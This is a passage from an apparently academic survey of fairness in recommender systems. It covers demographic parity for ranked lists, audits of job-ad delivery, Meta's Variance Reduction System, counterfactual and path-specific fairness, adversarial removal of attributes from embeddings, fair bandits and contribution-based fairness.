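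Kamishima and colleagues encountered this problem in *Considerations on Recommendation Independence for a Find-Good-Items Task* (2017). Their algorithm made preference scores, but not ranked lists, more independent of the sensitive attribute. They concluded that ranked lists need their own notion of independence.

One problem is that the formula above pools all items. Suppose a system predicts that every woman would rate nursing jobs 5 and engineering jobs 1, and that every man would do the reverse. In each group, half the predictions are 5 and half are 1, so parity holds over the whole output. But it fails completely for each kind of job, and if the list has only one slot, women see only nursing jobs and men see only engineering jobs.

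Applying the condition to each item's scores separately would detect this case but not every case. In the next example, two jobs compete for a single slot.

| Users | Score of job 1 | Score of job 2 | Job shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the women | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 |
| The other women | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Half the men | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The other men | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2 |

Job 1 scores 0.8 for half the men and half the women, and 0.4 for everyone else. Job 2 scores 0.9 for half of each group and 0.5 for the rest. Each job's scores are therefore independent of gender. But half the men see job 1 and no woman does, because whether an item is recommended depends on how its score compares with the scores of other items for the same user.

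For lists, then, the condition has to apply to what users see. For every item $i$, with $L_u$ again standing for the user's list:

$$P(i \in L_u \mid A=0) = P(i \in L_u \mid A=1)$$

A looser version requires only that each category of items take up the same average share of both groups' lists. A platform could then recommend engineering jobs equally often to men and women while showing the men management jobs and the women technician jobs. The strict version is hard to test in practice because most items in a large catalogue reach too few people. If three men and one woman saw a vacancy, the difference may well be due to chance.

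### Auditing the delivery of job advertisements

Advertising platforms act as recommenders when they use predictions of who will click to decide which of an advertiser's targeted users see an ad. A job ad can reach mostly men even if the advertiser targeted everyone. This skew does not prove discrimination, since the men in the audience might be better qualified for the job.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, controlled for qualifications by placing pairs of real ads for jobs that required similar qualifications. In each pair, one employer's staff was mostly male and the other's was not. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and at Instacart, which has many more women. Both jobs need someone who can drive, so a difference in qualifications cannot explain why one ad would reach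 a larger share of men. They ran both ads at the same time and for the same audience to control for other influences, such as more men than women being online that day.

Facebook delivered the ads in line with the gender make-up of the existing workforces, but the researchers did not find such a skew on LinkedIn. This is good evidence that Facebook reproduced occupational segregation between jobs that the same people could do. It does not show that the algorithm misjudged what users would click on, because women may have been more likely to click on the Instacart ad. That difference matters little to someone who believes in parity, because a qualified woman still missed a vacancy because of what other women tend to click on.

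This audit uses a looser standard than full demographic parity. A job ad may reach more men than women if more men are qualified, but among equally qualified people, who sees the ad must be independent of gender.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta, which owns Facebook, has applied a form of item-level parity to real users. In June 2022 the US government sued the company, alleging that it violated the Fair Housing Act by delivering housing ads in a way that discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. The parties settled within days. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that the company launched the system for American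 housing ads in January 2023 and for job and credit ads later that year. Roy Austin, then Meta's vice president of civil rights, wrote that the company could not wait for consensus on algorithmic fairness in areas where a history of unequal treatment still affects economic opportunity.

VRS compares two audiences for each ad. The eligible audience consists of the users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have recently seen any ad on Meta. The actual audience consists of those who see this ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out the formula. Let $E_g$ be group $g$'s share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in the last 30 days, where an impression is one showing of an ad to one user. Let $D_g$ be the group's share of this ad's impressions. Then

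$$\text{Variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g \left| E_g - D_g \right|$$

Variance here means the fraction of impressions that would have to move between groups for each group to get the share it is due, not variance in the statistical sense. If men and women are each due half the impressions, but men get 40% and women get 60%, the variance is 0.1, or 10%. When the variance is zero, the ad makes up the same fraction of the ads each group sees. For example, if eligible women see three times as many ads in total as eligible men, women should get three quarters of the ad's impressions.

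Ads on Meta compete for each viewing in an auction, in which the ad with the highest total value wins:

$$\text{Total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will click or take another action the advertiser wants. Once an ad has run for a while, VRS measures the ad's variance and starts raising or lowering the bid for individual users to bring the shares into line. Users state their own gender, while Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The component that adjusts bids receives an embedding of the user and the latest variance measurement, but not the individual user's gender or estimated race.

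The settlement set targets for the percentage of housing ads whose variance must fall below 10% and below 5%. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the main targets in January 2023, to be met by the end of that year (*Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*). An outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, checks the figures every four months. The table gives the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions and the results from Guidehouse's June and October 2024 reports, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*.

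| Variance of the ad | Target | January to April 2024 | May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, including the slightly lower targets for the larger set of ads with at least 300 impressions. Ads with fewer impressions are harder to balance, partly because of chance. If each of 300 impressions were equally likely to go to a man or a woman, about 8% of ads would still miss the 5% threshold, compared with fewer than 1% of ads with 1,000 impressions.

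Guidehouse checked Meta's percentages by recalculating them from totals that Meta supplied. Its results matched Meta's exactly, but it could not observe ad delivery directly. It also found, using artificial data, that the results for race were sensitive to how confident Meta must be before it assigns a user to a racial group.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying ads. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and once without the label. Because unlabelled housing ads break Meta's rules, they used ads for other things, including a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women, golf, and university courses. In all 18 pairs they compared by race, variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. There was little to correct by gender, since variance was already under 5% in 15 of 18 pairs.

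Outsiders cannot see the eligible shares, which is one weakness of this test. Imana and colleagues estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that had VRS switched on, so those ads were bound to lie closer to the baseline than they might have with an independent estimate. But ads as different as those for golf and hair products would be very unlikely to end up with a similar racial mix if the system did nothing.

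VRS made the distribution fairer, but ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost the advertiser 12% more. For the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad in four of six comparisons, a clear case of levelling down. The settlement does not prevent this, because its targets concern only the groups' shares and not how many people see an ad. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group than VRS did and cost less. The losses therefore seem to result from how Meta built the system rather than from parity itself.

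Counting impressions instead of people creates another loophole. Suppose each gender is due half of an ad's impressions. If the ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, its variance is zero. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for lawyers and enforcement agencies, argues that a fair system should equalise reach, the number of different people who see the ad.

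The targets also give every ad the same weight, regardless of how many impressions it receives. Meta is allowed to miss the 10% threshold for race on 19% of larger housing ads. Imana and colleagues used a sample of political ads to estimate how impressions are distributed. They calculated that if Meta used this allowance on the biggest ads, the exempt ads would account for 79% of all impressions. They do not show that Meta has done this, but nobody could tell from the published percentages if it had.

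VRS appears to do much less for job and credit ads, to which Meta extended it voluntarily, than for housing ads. Without VRS, 60% to 65% of the hair-product ad's impressions went to Black users. When the same ad was labelled as housing, the share fell to 43% to 44%, close to the estimated 42% of the eligible audience who were Black. When it was labelled as employment or credit, the share was 55% to 60%. The test repeated one ad on three audiences, so the size of the difference is uncertain. No legal target applies to job and credit ads.

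Court oversight of the settlement was due to last until June 27, 2026. A month earlier, according to its advertiser guide *Special Ad Categories*, Meta still barred advertisers from choosing the gender of the audience for housing, job and financial ads, and generally from choosing its age. Those rules limit whom an advertiser can target but do not control which of the targeted users see the ad. Meta has acknowledged that users' interests and activity can skew delivery between groups even when such rules are in force. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly whether VRS has continued to run since the oversight period ended.

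### What users want

Demographic parity ignores what users want, which a recommender is meant to predict. Its supporters reply that platforms do not know what users want either, because a predicted click rate reflects what a person and similar people clicked on among the things a platform chose to show them. Ebadolahi recommends that platforms "solicit and act on user preferences" about ads for economic opportunities instead of relying on their own judgements of relevance. VRS also falls short of this standard, since it changes who sees an ad without asking users what they want.

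Parity also leaves more room for individual preferences than the objection suggests, because it does not require every user to get the same list. If 10% of women and 10% of men see an engineering vacancy, they can be the women and men most interested in engineering. The auction under VRS still takes each user's estimated interest into account. Parity forbids showing the job to fewer women because women on average click on such jobs less. But it does not guarantee a sensible choice within each group. A platform could pick the most interested men and choose the women at random. Hardt and colleagues raised a similar objection about loans.

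Asking users about their interests could also undermine parity. If fewer women than men said they wanted engineering jobs, a recommender that matched everyone's answers perfectly would show women fewer of those jobs and so violate parity. A supporter of parity could accept this and treat parity as a stopgap for platforms that have only click data. Or they could argue that the answers themselves result from unequal opportunity, for instance because girls saw few women in engineering when they were choosing what to study. In that case, even if a woman truthfully said what she wanted, her answer would not settle what a fair system should show her.

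## No causal influence of group membership

Both criteria so far compare groups, either by how accurate their recommendations are or by how often an item reaches them. Such a comparison cannot show why a gap arose, but whether a decision is discriminatory depends on why it was made. For example, an employer who rejects a woman because she is a woman wrongs her even if the firm hires as many women as men, while an employer who hires mostly men may have wronged nobody.

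In the standard example, graduate admissions at Berkeley, the university admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the case to argue that admitting more women until the overall rates match could be unfair to male applicants. Similarly, if a recommender shows women fewer engineering jobs than men, it may be reacting to their gender, to jobs an earlier system hid from them, or to their interests. Hardt and colleagues showed with their two imaginary worlds that statistics alone may not distinguish such explanations, so causal criteria start from a model of what causes what.

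### Causal models and the three steps of a counterfactual

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use the structural causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A model has observed variables, such as gender and clicks, and background variables $U$, which nobody observes and nothing else in the model causes. It also has one function for each observed variable, called a structural equation, which computes the variable from its direct causes:

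$$V_i = f_i(\text{direct causes of } V_i,\ U_i)$$

Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the model into a causal graph, which must contain no loops. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged.

On the job platform from the previous section, half of each gender would click on an engineering job if they saw one, but 80% of the men and only 20% of the women have seen one. One model that fits these figures has two background variables: whether the person is interested, and luck, a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. The platform shows the job to men whose luck is below 0.8 and to women whose luck is below 0.2. A person clicks if they see the job and are interested.

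It takes three steps to calculate whether a woman who has never clicked on an engineering job would have clicked on one if she had been a man.

1. Infer the background variables from what is known about her (abduction). Of every 100 women, 50 are not interested, 10 are interested and clicked, and 40 are interested but never saw the job. A woman without a click therefore has a 40/90, or 44%, chance of being interested.
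2. Change the attribute (action). The cut-off for luck rises from 0.2 to 0.8, while her interest and luck stay as they are.
3. Recompute everything that follows (prediction). Of the 40 interested women who missed the job, 30 have luck between 0.2 and 0.8. They would have seen the job as men, and clicked. The answer is 30/90, or one in three.

The woman's history changes along with her gender here, whereas an attribute-flip test keeps the history fixed.

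### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor $\hat Y$ counterfactually fair if, for every person with attribute $a$ and other observed features $x$, every possible prediction $y$ and every other value $a'$ of the attribute,

$$P(\hat Y_{a}=y \mid x, a) = P(\hat Y_{a'}=y \mid x, a)$$

Here $\hat Y_{a'}$ is the prediction the person would get if the attribute were set to $a'$. Both sides use the same evidence about the same person and differ only in the attribute set in the second step. A recommender that offers engineering jobs to everyone who has clicked on one fails this test, because a third of the women who get no offer would have got one if they had been men.

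Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the data can even make a fair system unfair. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges people of that race, even if it doesn't record race. If the relationships are linear, an insurer that uses both race and car colour can work out how much of the preference for red comes from aggression, and so set counterfactually fair prices. In the job example, a system also needs to know users' gender to interpret a missing click correctly. A woman who hasn't clicked has a 44% chance of being interested, but a man who hasn't clicked has only a 17% chance, since most men have seen the job.

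Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the sensitive attribute does not influence, directly or through other variables. These variables have the same values in the actual and counterfactual worlds, so any prediction computed from them is also the same. A predictor that uses a variable the attribute influences is counterfactually fair only if the influences cancel out, which they generally do not. Their algorithm therefore infers the background variables first and predicts from those.

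This is a problem for collaborative filtering, which learns from interaction histories. If gender affects what people watch or which jobs they see, it also affects those histories, which makes the recommender's main input suspect.

Unlike equal accuracy, the definition also does not treat the recorded outcome as the standard of success. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a city that predicts crime from arrests. Some neighbourhoods have more arrests because they have more police, and applying equality of opportunity to arrest records would not correct for that. However, the definition does not require good predictions, so a recommender that picks films at random is counterfactually fair.

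### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

In most recommenders, gender can reach the list through a chain:

$$\text{gender} \to \text{history} \to \text{embedding} \to \text{list}$$

A system that uses the user's profile adds a direct arrow from gender to the list. Suppose such a system shows an engineering job to 80% of men who have clicked on one before and 10% of men who have not, while the corresponding rates for women are 75% and 5%. With the click rates from the example, 40% for men and 10% for women, the job reaches 38% of men and 12% of women. Suppose also that women on the platform happen to be younger than men and that the system shows younger people fewer of these jobs, which widens the gap an auditor observes from 26 to 30 points.

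*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) gives formulas that split such a gap into parts. Let $L=1$ if the job is on the list, and let $A=1$ for women and $A=0$ for men. $L_{1,H_0}$ is the value of $L$ for someone the system treats as a woman but who has the history they would have had as a man.

| Quantity | Formula | Example, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | $P(L=1 \mid A=1) - P(L=1 \mid A=0)$ | −30 |
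| Total effect | $P(L_1=1) - P(L_0=1)$ | −26 |
| Direct effect | $P(L_{1,H_0}=1) - P(L_{0,H_0}=1)$ | −5 |
| Indirect effect, through the history | $P(L_{0,H_1}=1) - P(L_{0,H_0}=1)$ | −21 |
| Spurious effect | Observed gap minus total effect | −4 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here only because the system subtracts 5 points for every woman, whatever her history. Deleting gender from the profile would remove the direct effect and leave the indirect effect, which is four times as large.

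The indirect effect can combine several paths. Gender may influence a user's history through what the platform showed the user or through what the user likes, and many people would object only to the first. A path-specific effect measures the influence along chosen paths only. *PopResume* (2026), a test of AI systems that screen job applicants, separates the influence that runs through job-relevant qualifications from the influence through proxies for demographic group. Because qualifications and proxies may affect each other, the result can depend on which one the test changes first, so it averages over both orders.

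Recommender researchers have removed either the total effect of the attribute or only its effects along the paths they consider unfair.

### Removing an attribute from the user embedding

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, took the first approach. (Most of this team also proposed user-oriented group fairness, described earlier.) They call a recommender counterfactually fair if, for every user with sensitive features $z$ and other features $x$, every possible top-K list $\ell$ and every other value $z'$ of the sensitive features,

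$$P(L_{z}=\ell \mid x, z) = P(L_{z'}=\ell \mid x, z)$$

The other features include only those that the sensitive features do not influence. In the team's causal graph, a sensitive feature affects the list only through the user embedding, so the team concludes that making the embedding statistically independent of the feature is enough. A classifier should then be unable to guess a user's gender from their embedding.

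They achieve this with adversarial training, in which two networks work against each other. The first is a filter, a small neural network that turns the embedding $r_u$ into a new embedding $r_u^*$ of the same length. The second is a classifier that learns to guess the user's gender from $r_u^*$. The recommender and the filter together minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum \big( \mathcal{L}_{\text{Rec}} - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_C \big)$$

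where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Rec}}$ is the recommendation error and $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the classifier's error. The minus sign means that the filter improves when the classifier does worse. After each update of the recommender and filter, the classifier gets ten updates of its own to reduce $\mathcal{L}_C$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the operator will give up for independence. If it is too large, the filter can satisfy the classifier's part of the formula by giving every user the same embedding, which reveals nothing about gender and nothing about taste either.

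To argue that this training works, Li and colleagues compare it to a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces fake data and a classifier learns to distinguish them from real data. An earlier proof shows that the fake data end up with the same distribution as the real data if both networks are flexible enough, the classifier reaches its optimum at each stage, and each update of the generator then improves the shared objective. With women's embeddings as the fake data and men's as the real data, the two groups' embeddings would end up with the same distribution under these conditions. But ten updates need not bring a classifier to its optimum, and nobody can be sure that a given network is flexible enough, so experiments are needed to test whether training has removed the attribute from the embeddings.

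The team tested the method on about a million ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users. After training, they fitted a new classifier to the filtered embeddings of 80% of the users and tested it on the rest. They report its AUC, which for gender is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score for being a woman than it gives a randomly chosen man. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows the results for BiasedMF, a matrix factorisation model that also allows for some films being popular with everyone. Its NDCG@5 was 0.496 without a filter.

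| Attribute removed | AUC before | AUC after | NDCG@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.787 | 0.535 | 0.478 |
| Age | 0.840 | 0.560 | 0.474 |
| Occupation | 0.606 | 0.526 | 0.475 |

The model never received users' genders, but its embeddings still contained a good deal of information about them. The filter removed most of this information and reduced NDCG by less than 4%. These scores come from an easy test that ranks a held-out film against 100 others the user has not rated, so the drop could be different with a full catalogue.

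The filter worked less well in one of the three other models, a deep network, where a classifier could still predict gender with an AUC of 0.607. The new classifiers also had the same design as those used in training, so a different design might find traces that these missed.

Li and colleagues use "personalized" to mean that each user chooses which attributes the system should ignore. One of their two methods trains a separate filter for every combination of attributes, so three attributes require 7 filters and ten require 1,023. The other trains one filter per attribute and averages the results. For gender in BiasedMF, the averaging method was slightly worse on both AUC (0.552) and NDCG (0.465).

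### Independence and the individual

The training enforces a statistical condition that a system can meet even when gender determines what every user sees. Suppose half of men and half of women conform to what others expect of their gender, and the rest do the opposite. Conforming men watch westerns and conforming women watch romances, while the rest watch the other genre. Half of each gender then watches westerns, so nobody can guess a user's gender from their history or from an embedding learned from it. But if any user's gender had been different, that user would have watched the other genre and received the other recommendations.

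Such a system violates the definition of Kusner and colleagues, which considers everything observed about the person, including the history. It satisfies the definition of Li and colleagues, which leaves the history out because gender influences it. Their definition compares the range of lists that people with certain features would get in the two worlds, rather than following one person between them. This brings it close to demographic parity, though how close is disputed. Real tastes are unlikely to cancel out as neatly as in this example, but a low AUC cannot rule it out.

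A low AUC also does not show that the system serves both groups equally well, because an embedding may contain no trace of gender and still predict men's choices better than women's. Li and colleagues averaged NDCG over all users, so their main results do not show which group lost accuracy. If 30% of users were women, the average fall of 0.018 could mean a fall of 0.061 for women and none for men. *Comprehensive Fair Meta-learned Recommender System* (2022) treats removing the attribute from the embedding and equalising performance between groups as separate aims, and trains an adversary for each.

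### Later methods

Zhu, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment*, observe that erasing gender also erases useful information it shares with attributes the user is happy for the system to use, such as occupation. Their model learns a separate embedding for each attribute, plus one for tastes unrelated to any of them. When a user asks it to ignore gender, it combines all the embeddings except the one for gender, so one model can serve every combination of requests. But if occupation and gender are related, an embedding that keeps everything about occupation also keeps some information about gender, so the combined embedding cannot be fully independent of gender.

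*Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (2025) reweights the interactions in a user's history. It compares the ranking from a model built for accuracy with the ranking from a model without sensitive information. If an item ranks lower in the second, the method treats the user's interaction with it as carrying sensitive information and gives that interaction less weight.

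Newer recommenders also use the items' pictures, text and sound, which adds causal paths from gender to the recommendations. In *Causality-Inspired Fair Representation Learning for Multimodal Recommendation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to guess users' gender, age and occupation from the content of the items those users had chosen. The guesses improved as they used more kinds of content, such as film posters and plots. Li and colleagues filtered only the user embedding, which is no longer enough because a recommendation score combines it with an item embedding. Chen, Chen and colleagues conclude that both embeddings must be independent of the sensitive attribute.

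Adversarial training can be unstable, and Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, replace it with algebra. Their recommender is a small language model that reads a user's recent films as text and picks the next one. They fit a simple classifier that guesses gender from the model's internal representation of this text, find the direction in which the classifier separates women from men, and remove that direction. They then repeat the process with a new classifier until little information is left. If the rows of a matrix $W$ hold the directions, one formula removes them all:

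$$P = I - W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} W$$

A simple classifier can miss curved patterns, so Cui and colleagues first add thousands of extra coordinates that make such patterns visible. The language model cannot accept the longer representation, so they keep only the block of $P$ that acts on the original coordinates. That block is not guaranteed to remove any information about gender. If there is one original coordinate and one extra one, and the classifier weights them equally, the full formula removes their sum, but the block only halves the original coordinate, which leaves gender as easy to guess as before. The evidence that the method works therefore has to come from the experiments.

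On MovieLens, the distance of the AUC for predicting gender from 0.5 fell from 0.219 to 0.009. The model picked the right film out of 100 in 40% of tests, down from 58%. This is a large loss of accuracy, although an earlier adversarial method managed only 27%. When gender, age and occupation were removed together, the model picked the right film in 56% of tests, probably because an extra component, designed for removing several attributes at once, restores information useful for recommendation.

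Cui and colleagues define fairness by whether the recommendations would change if the user's attribute were different, but measure it by whether a classifier can guess the attribute, since testing every counterfactual prompt would be infeasible. *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (2026) notes that researchers evaluate many such systems this way. Finding out whether women would have been shown different films had they been men also requires looking at the recommendation lists.

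### Keeping some of the influence

Zhu, Guo and colleagues think that removing every influence of a sensitive attribute goes too far, and call the result "over-fairness". They give the example of a shop that recommends chopsticks to East Asian customers, which they think few people would find offensive. Some customers might well object, though, so it is hard to decide in advance which influences are acceptable.

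Path-specific methods for classifiers limit effects along discriminatory paths but not along others. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes one such method from 2018. These methods usually require naming and measuring the variables on each path. Recommenders rarely have such measurements, because the causes of a click are mostly hidden. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that two hidden variables per user are enough. The first, $M_f$, carries every acceptable influence of the sensitive attribute, such as cultural background, along with the rest of the user's taste. The second, $M_b$, carries all other influence of the attribute, which they treat as unfair, including stereotypes and the effects of what an earlier recommender showed.

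They then imagine a user whose attribute has its real value $s$ along the fair path and another value $s'$ along the unfair ones. With $R$ for the user's interactions, the path-specific bias is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{s'}(M_f(s), M_b(s')) \mid x, s\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R_{s}(M_f(s), M_b(s)) \mid x, s\big]$$

An ordinary recommender reproduces this bias because its embeddings encode both hidden variables. Removing all of the attribute's influence brings the bias to zero but also removes the influence that runs through $M_f$. Zhu and colleagues aim to change as little as possible, so they recommend from $M_f$ alone and let the attribute still influence $M_f$.

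Neither $M_b$ nor $M_f$ can be observed, so the method separates them using complaints from a small group of users who have said which recommendations they consider unfair. A neural network infers both variables from each user's history and attributes, and it must predict the complaints from $M_b$ alone. An adversary checks that $M_f$ contains no further information about $M_b$ once the attribute is known. The network can then estimate $M_b$ for users who have never complained.

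They tested the method on job recommendations, using artificial records that a model had generated from LinkedIn data to protect users' privacy. The sensitive attributes were age, gender and education. A recommendation counted as unfair if the user had dismissed the job. The last column of the table gives the rate at which dismissed jobs appeared in the top ten.

| Treatment of the attributes | Recall@20 | Dismissed jobs in top 10 |
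|---|---|---|
| Use them freely | 0.206 | 0.072 |
| Leave them out of the input | 0.167 | 0.070 |
| Remove all their influence by adversarial training | 0.157 | 0.059 |
| Remove only the unfair influence | 0.202 | 0.065 |

The path-specific method kept nearly all the recall of the system that used the attributes freely, and reduced dismissed jobs by about half as much as total removal did. On partly simulated MovieLens data, the reduction was smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs, so the LinkedIn result is stronger.

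A dismissed job is weak evidence of unfairness, because people dismiss jobs that are too far away or that they already know about. Users can also complain only about jobs they have seen. A woman who never saw an engineering job cannot report that it was missing, so a method that learns from complaints may overlook the harm that worries supporters of demographic parity.

### Equal expected reward

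Huang, Zhang and Wu (2021), in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit*, apply the counterfactual to how much a user benefits, not to what the user sees. A bandit algorithm recommends one item to each user who arrives, observes a reward such as a click, and uses it to choose better for the next user. Let $\pi$ be the rule for choosing items and $R(\pi, s)$ the reward when the user's attribute is set to $s$. The rule is fair to a user with features $x$ if

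$$\big|\, \mathbb{E}[R(\pi, s^+) \mid x] - \mathbb{E}[R(\pi, s^-) \mid x] \,\big| \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the largest difference the operator will accept. This resembles equal accuracy, except that it compares each user with their own counterfactual and not with the average of another group.

The algorithm estimates each item's reward for the user as they are and its reward if their attribute were different. It discards every item for which the difference might exceed $\tau$, allowing for uncertainty, and picks the most promising of the rest. In one simulation of an email advertising campaign, with gender among the user features, the algorithm made no unfair choices in 5,000 rounds at $\tau = 0.1$, while three algorithms without the constraint made between 3,030 and 3,473. Compared with the best possible choices, the algorithm lost more total reward under the stricter limit, 392 at $\tau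 = 0.1$ against 314 at $\tau = 0.5$.

In a second test, with video recommendations, an algorithm that aimed for equal average rewards between groups broke the individual condition in 2,053 of 5,000 rounds at $\tau = 0.1$, so equal averages did not protect individual users. But Huang and colleagues computed the rewards in both tests from a formula and gave their own algorithm a causal graph, so the results show that it works as intended when its assumptions hold.

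The condition can block good recommendations when taste depends on the user's attribute, because the calculation changes that attribute and keeps the item the same. If a woman has an 80% chance of enjoying a romance film but would have had a 40% chance as a man, the algorithm cannot recommend it to her unless $\tau$ is at least 0.4. She then misses a film she would probably like, without any benefit to men.

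### What each method assumes about the graph

| Method | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Kusner and colleagues | The full set of structural equations is known, along with how the background variables vary |
| Li and colleagues | The attribute reaches the list only through the user embedding |
| Chen and colleagues | It can also reach the list through the items' content |
| Zhu and colleagues (path-specific) | One hidden variable carries all fair influence and another all unfair influence; complaints help to identify the second; no hidden factor distorts the estimated effects |
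| Huang and colleagues | The graph is known and has no hidden common causes; in every round at least one rule for choosing items is fair enough |

Li and colleagues' method appears to need the least, but it has trouble when a sensitive attribute and people's purchases share a cause. They also applied it to insurance customers, with marital status and occupation among the sensitive attributes. Age plausibly influences both whether people are married and which insurance they need. Making the embedding independent of marital status would then remove some of the influence of age, even though marriage did not cause it. The problem is smaller for gender, which has few causes that also shape people's purchases.

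Huang and colleagues can calculate their counterfactual exactly only if the sensitive attribute does not influence the user's other features. But gender often influences income, and the graph is not enough to determine what a particular woman would have earned as a man. In such cases they calculate the reward for the most and least favourable incomes, which gives a range. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) also deals with effects that the data only partly determine, using scores that predict reoffending as its example.

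Luo, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* that causal assumptions cannot be verified without an experiment, and that results remain sensitive to them no matter how large the sample is.

Even an experiment may not be enough to determine an individual counterfactual. Suppose the job platform in the example shows engineering jobs to women whose luck is above 0.8, instead of below 0.2 as in the first model. It still shows the jobs to 20% of women and 80% of men, so every observable figure stays the same. But every interested woman who missed the job now has luck below 0.8 and would have seen it if she had been a man. The chance that a woman who didn't click would have clicked as a man rises from 33% to 44%.

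The choice of causal graph can also determine whether an analysis finds a problem. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) analyses the same approval decisions with two causal models, only one of which has a direct arrow from gender to the outcome. At one cut-off, the model with the arrow implies that the approval rate would be 45 percentage points lower if all applicants were women than if all were men, while the other implies that it would be about 10 points higher. A moral objection to direct effects of gender is not evidence that the model without the arrow is true, though it may lead someone to prefer that model.

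## Reasons why unequal accuracy can be fair

The criteria discussed so far all define fairness as some kind of equality, whether in accuracy, in what groups see, or between a user's actual and counterfactual recommendations. Opponents of equal accuracy think that an accuracy gap between groups can be fair. Their reasons differ, and they often disagree about which gaps are acceptable.

### Better service for users who contribute more

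A recommender learns from its users' data, and some users supply much more of it than others. Zhang, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Aligning Performance with Contribution*, argue that enforcing equality may limit accuracy for the users who contribute most, and so weaken their reason to keep contributing. They propose that these users should get service at least as good as everyone else's. The principle is meant for settings where feedback is voluntary, and it would supplement protections for groups such as women.

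They estimate each user's contribution during the early stages of training an ordinary model:

$$C_u = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\bar V_u + \bar A_u + \bar G_u\right)$$

$V_u$ is the number of the user's interactions. $A_u$ is the average training error on them with its sign reversed, so it is high when the model predicts the user's choices well. $G_u$ is the average size of the gradient, which shows how strongly each interaction pushes the model's parameters to change. The bars mean that all three are first put on a common scale. Zhang and colleagues then sort users into groups with similar scores and set two conditions. If group $j$ has a lower average contribution than group $k$, its average accuracy must not be higher:

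$$C_j < C_k \;\Rightarrow\; M_j \le M_k$$

And within each group, accuracy should vary as little as possible from user to user.

Equal accuracy for every group would meet the first condition, which only rules out higher accuracy for groups that contribute less. But Zhang and colleagues measure success by the rank correlation between contribution and accuracy, which reaches its maximum only if accuracy rises with each step up in contribution. A system can therefore score higher on their measure by having gaps that their definition does not require.

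The score is also partly circular. Because $A_u$ is high for users whose choices the model already predicts well, people with common tastes count as larger contributors, and the criterion then allows the system to serve them better. The gradient term has the opposite effect, since badly predicted interactions tend to have larger gradients. Two of the score's three parts therefore partly cancel out, and the number of interactions matters most. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the score measures anyone's "entitlement", so their argument depends more on incentives than on what users deserve.

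To make that case, they imagine $N$ identical users who each choose how much data $c$ to supply, at a cost $\phi(c)$ that rises faster and faster. Total accuracy $A$ grows with the total amount of data, with diminishing returns. If the system divides accuracy equally, each user receives only $1/N$ of any improvement their data brings, and stops supplying data when

$$\frac{1}{N}A'(Nc) = \phi'(c)$$

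If it divides accuracy in proportion to contribution, supplying more data also wins the user a larger share, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{A(Nc)}{Nc} + \frac{1}{N}A'(Nc) = \phi'(c)$$

The added term is positive, so everyone supplies more data and total accuracy rises.

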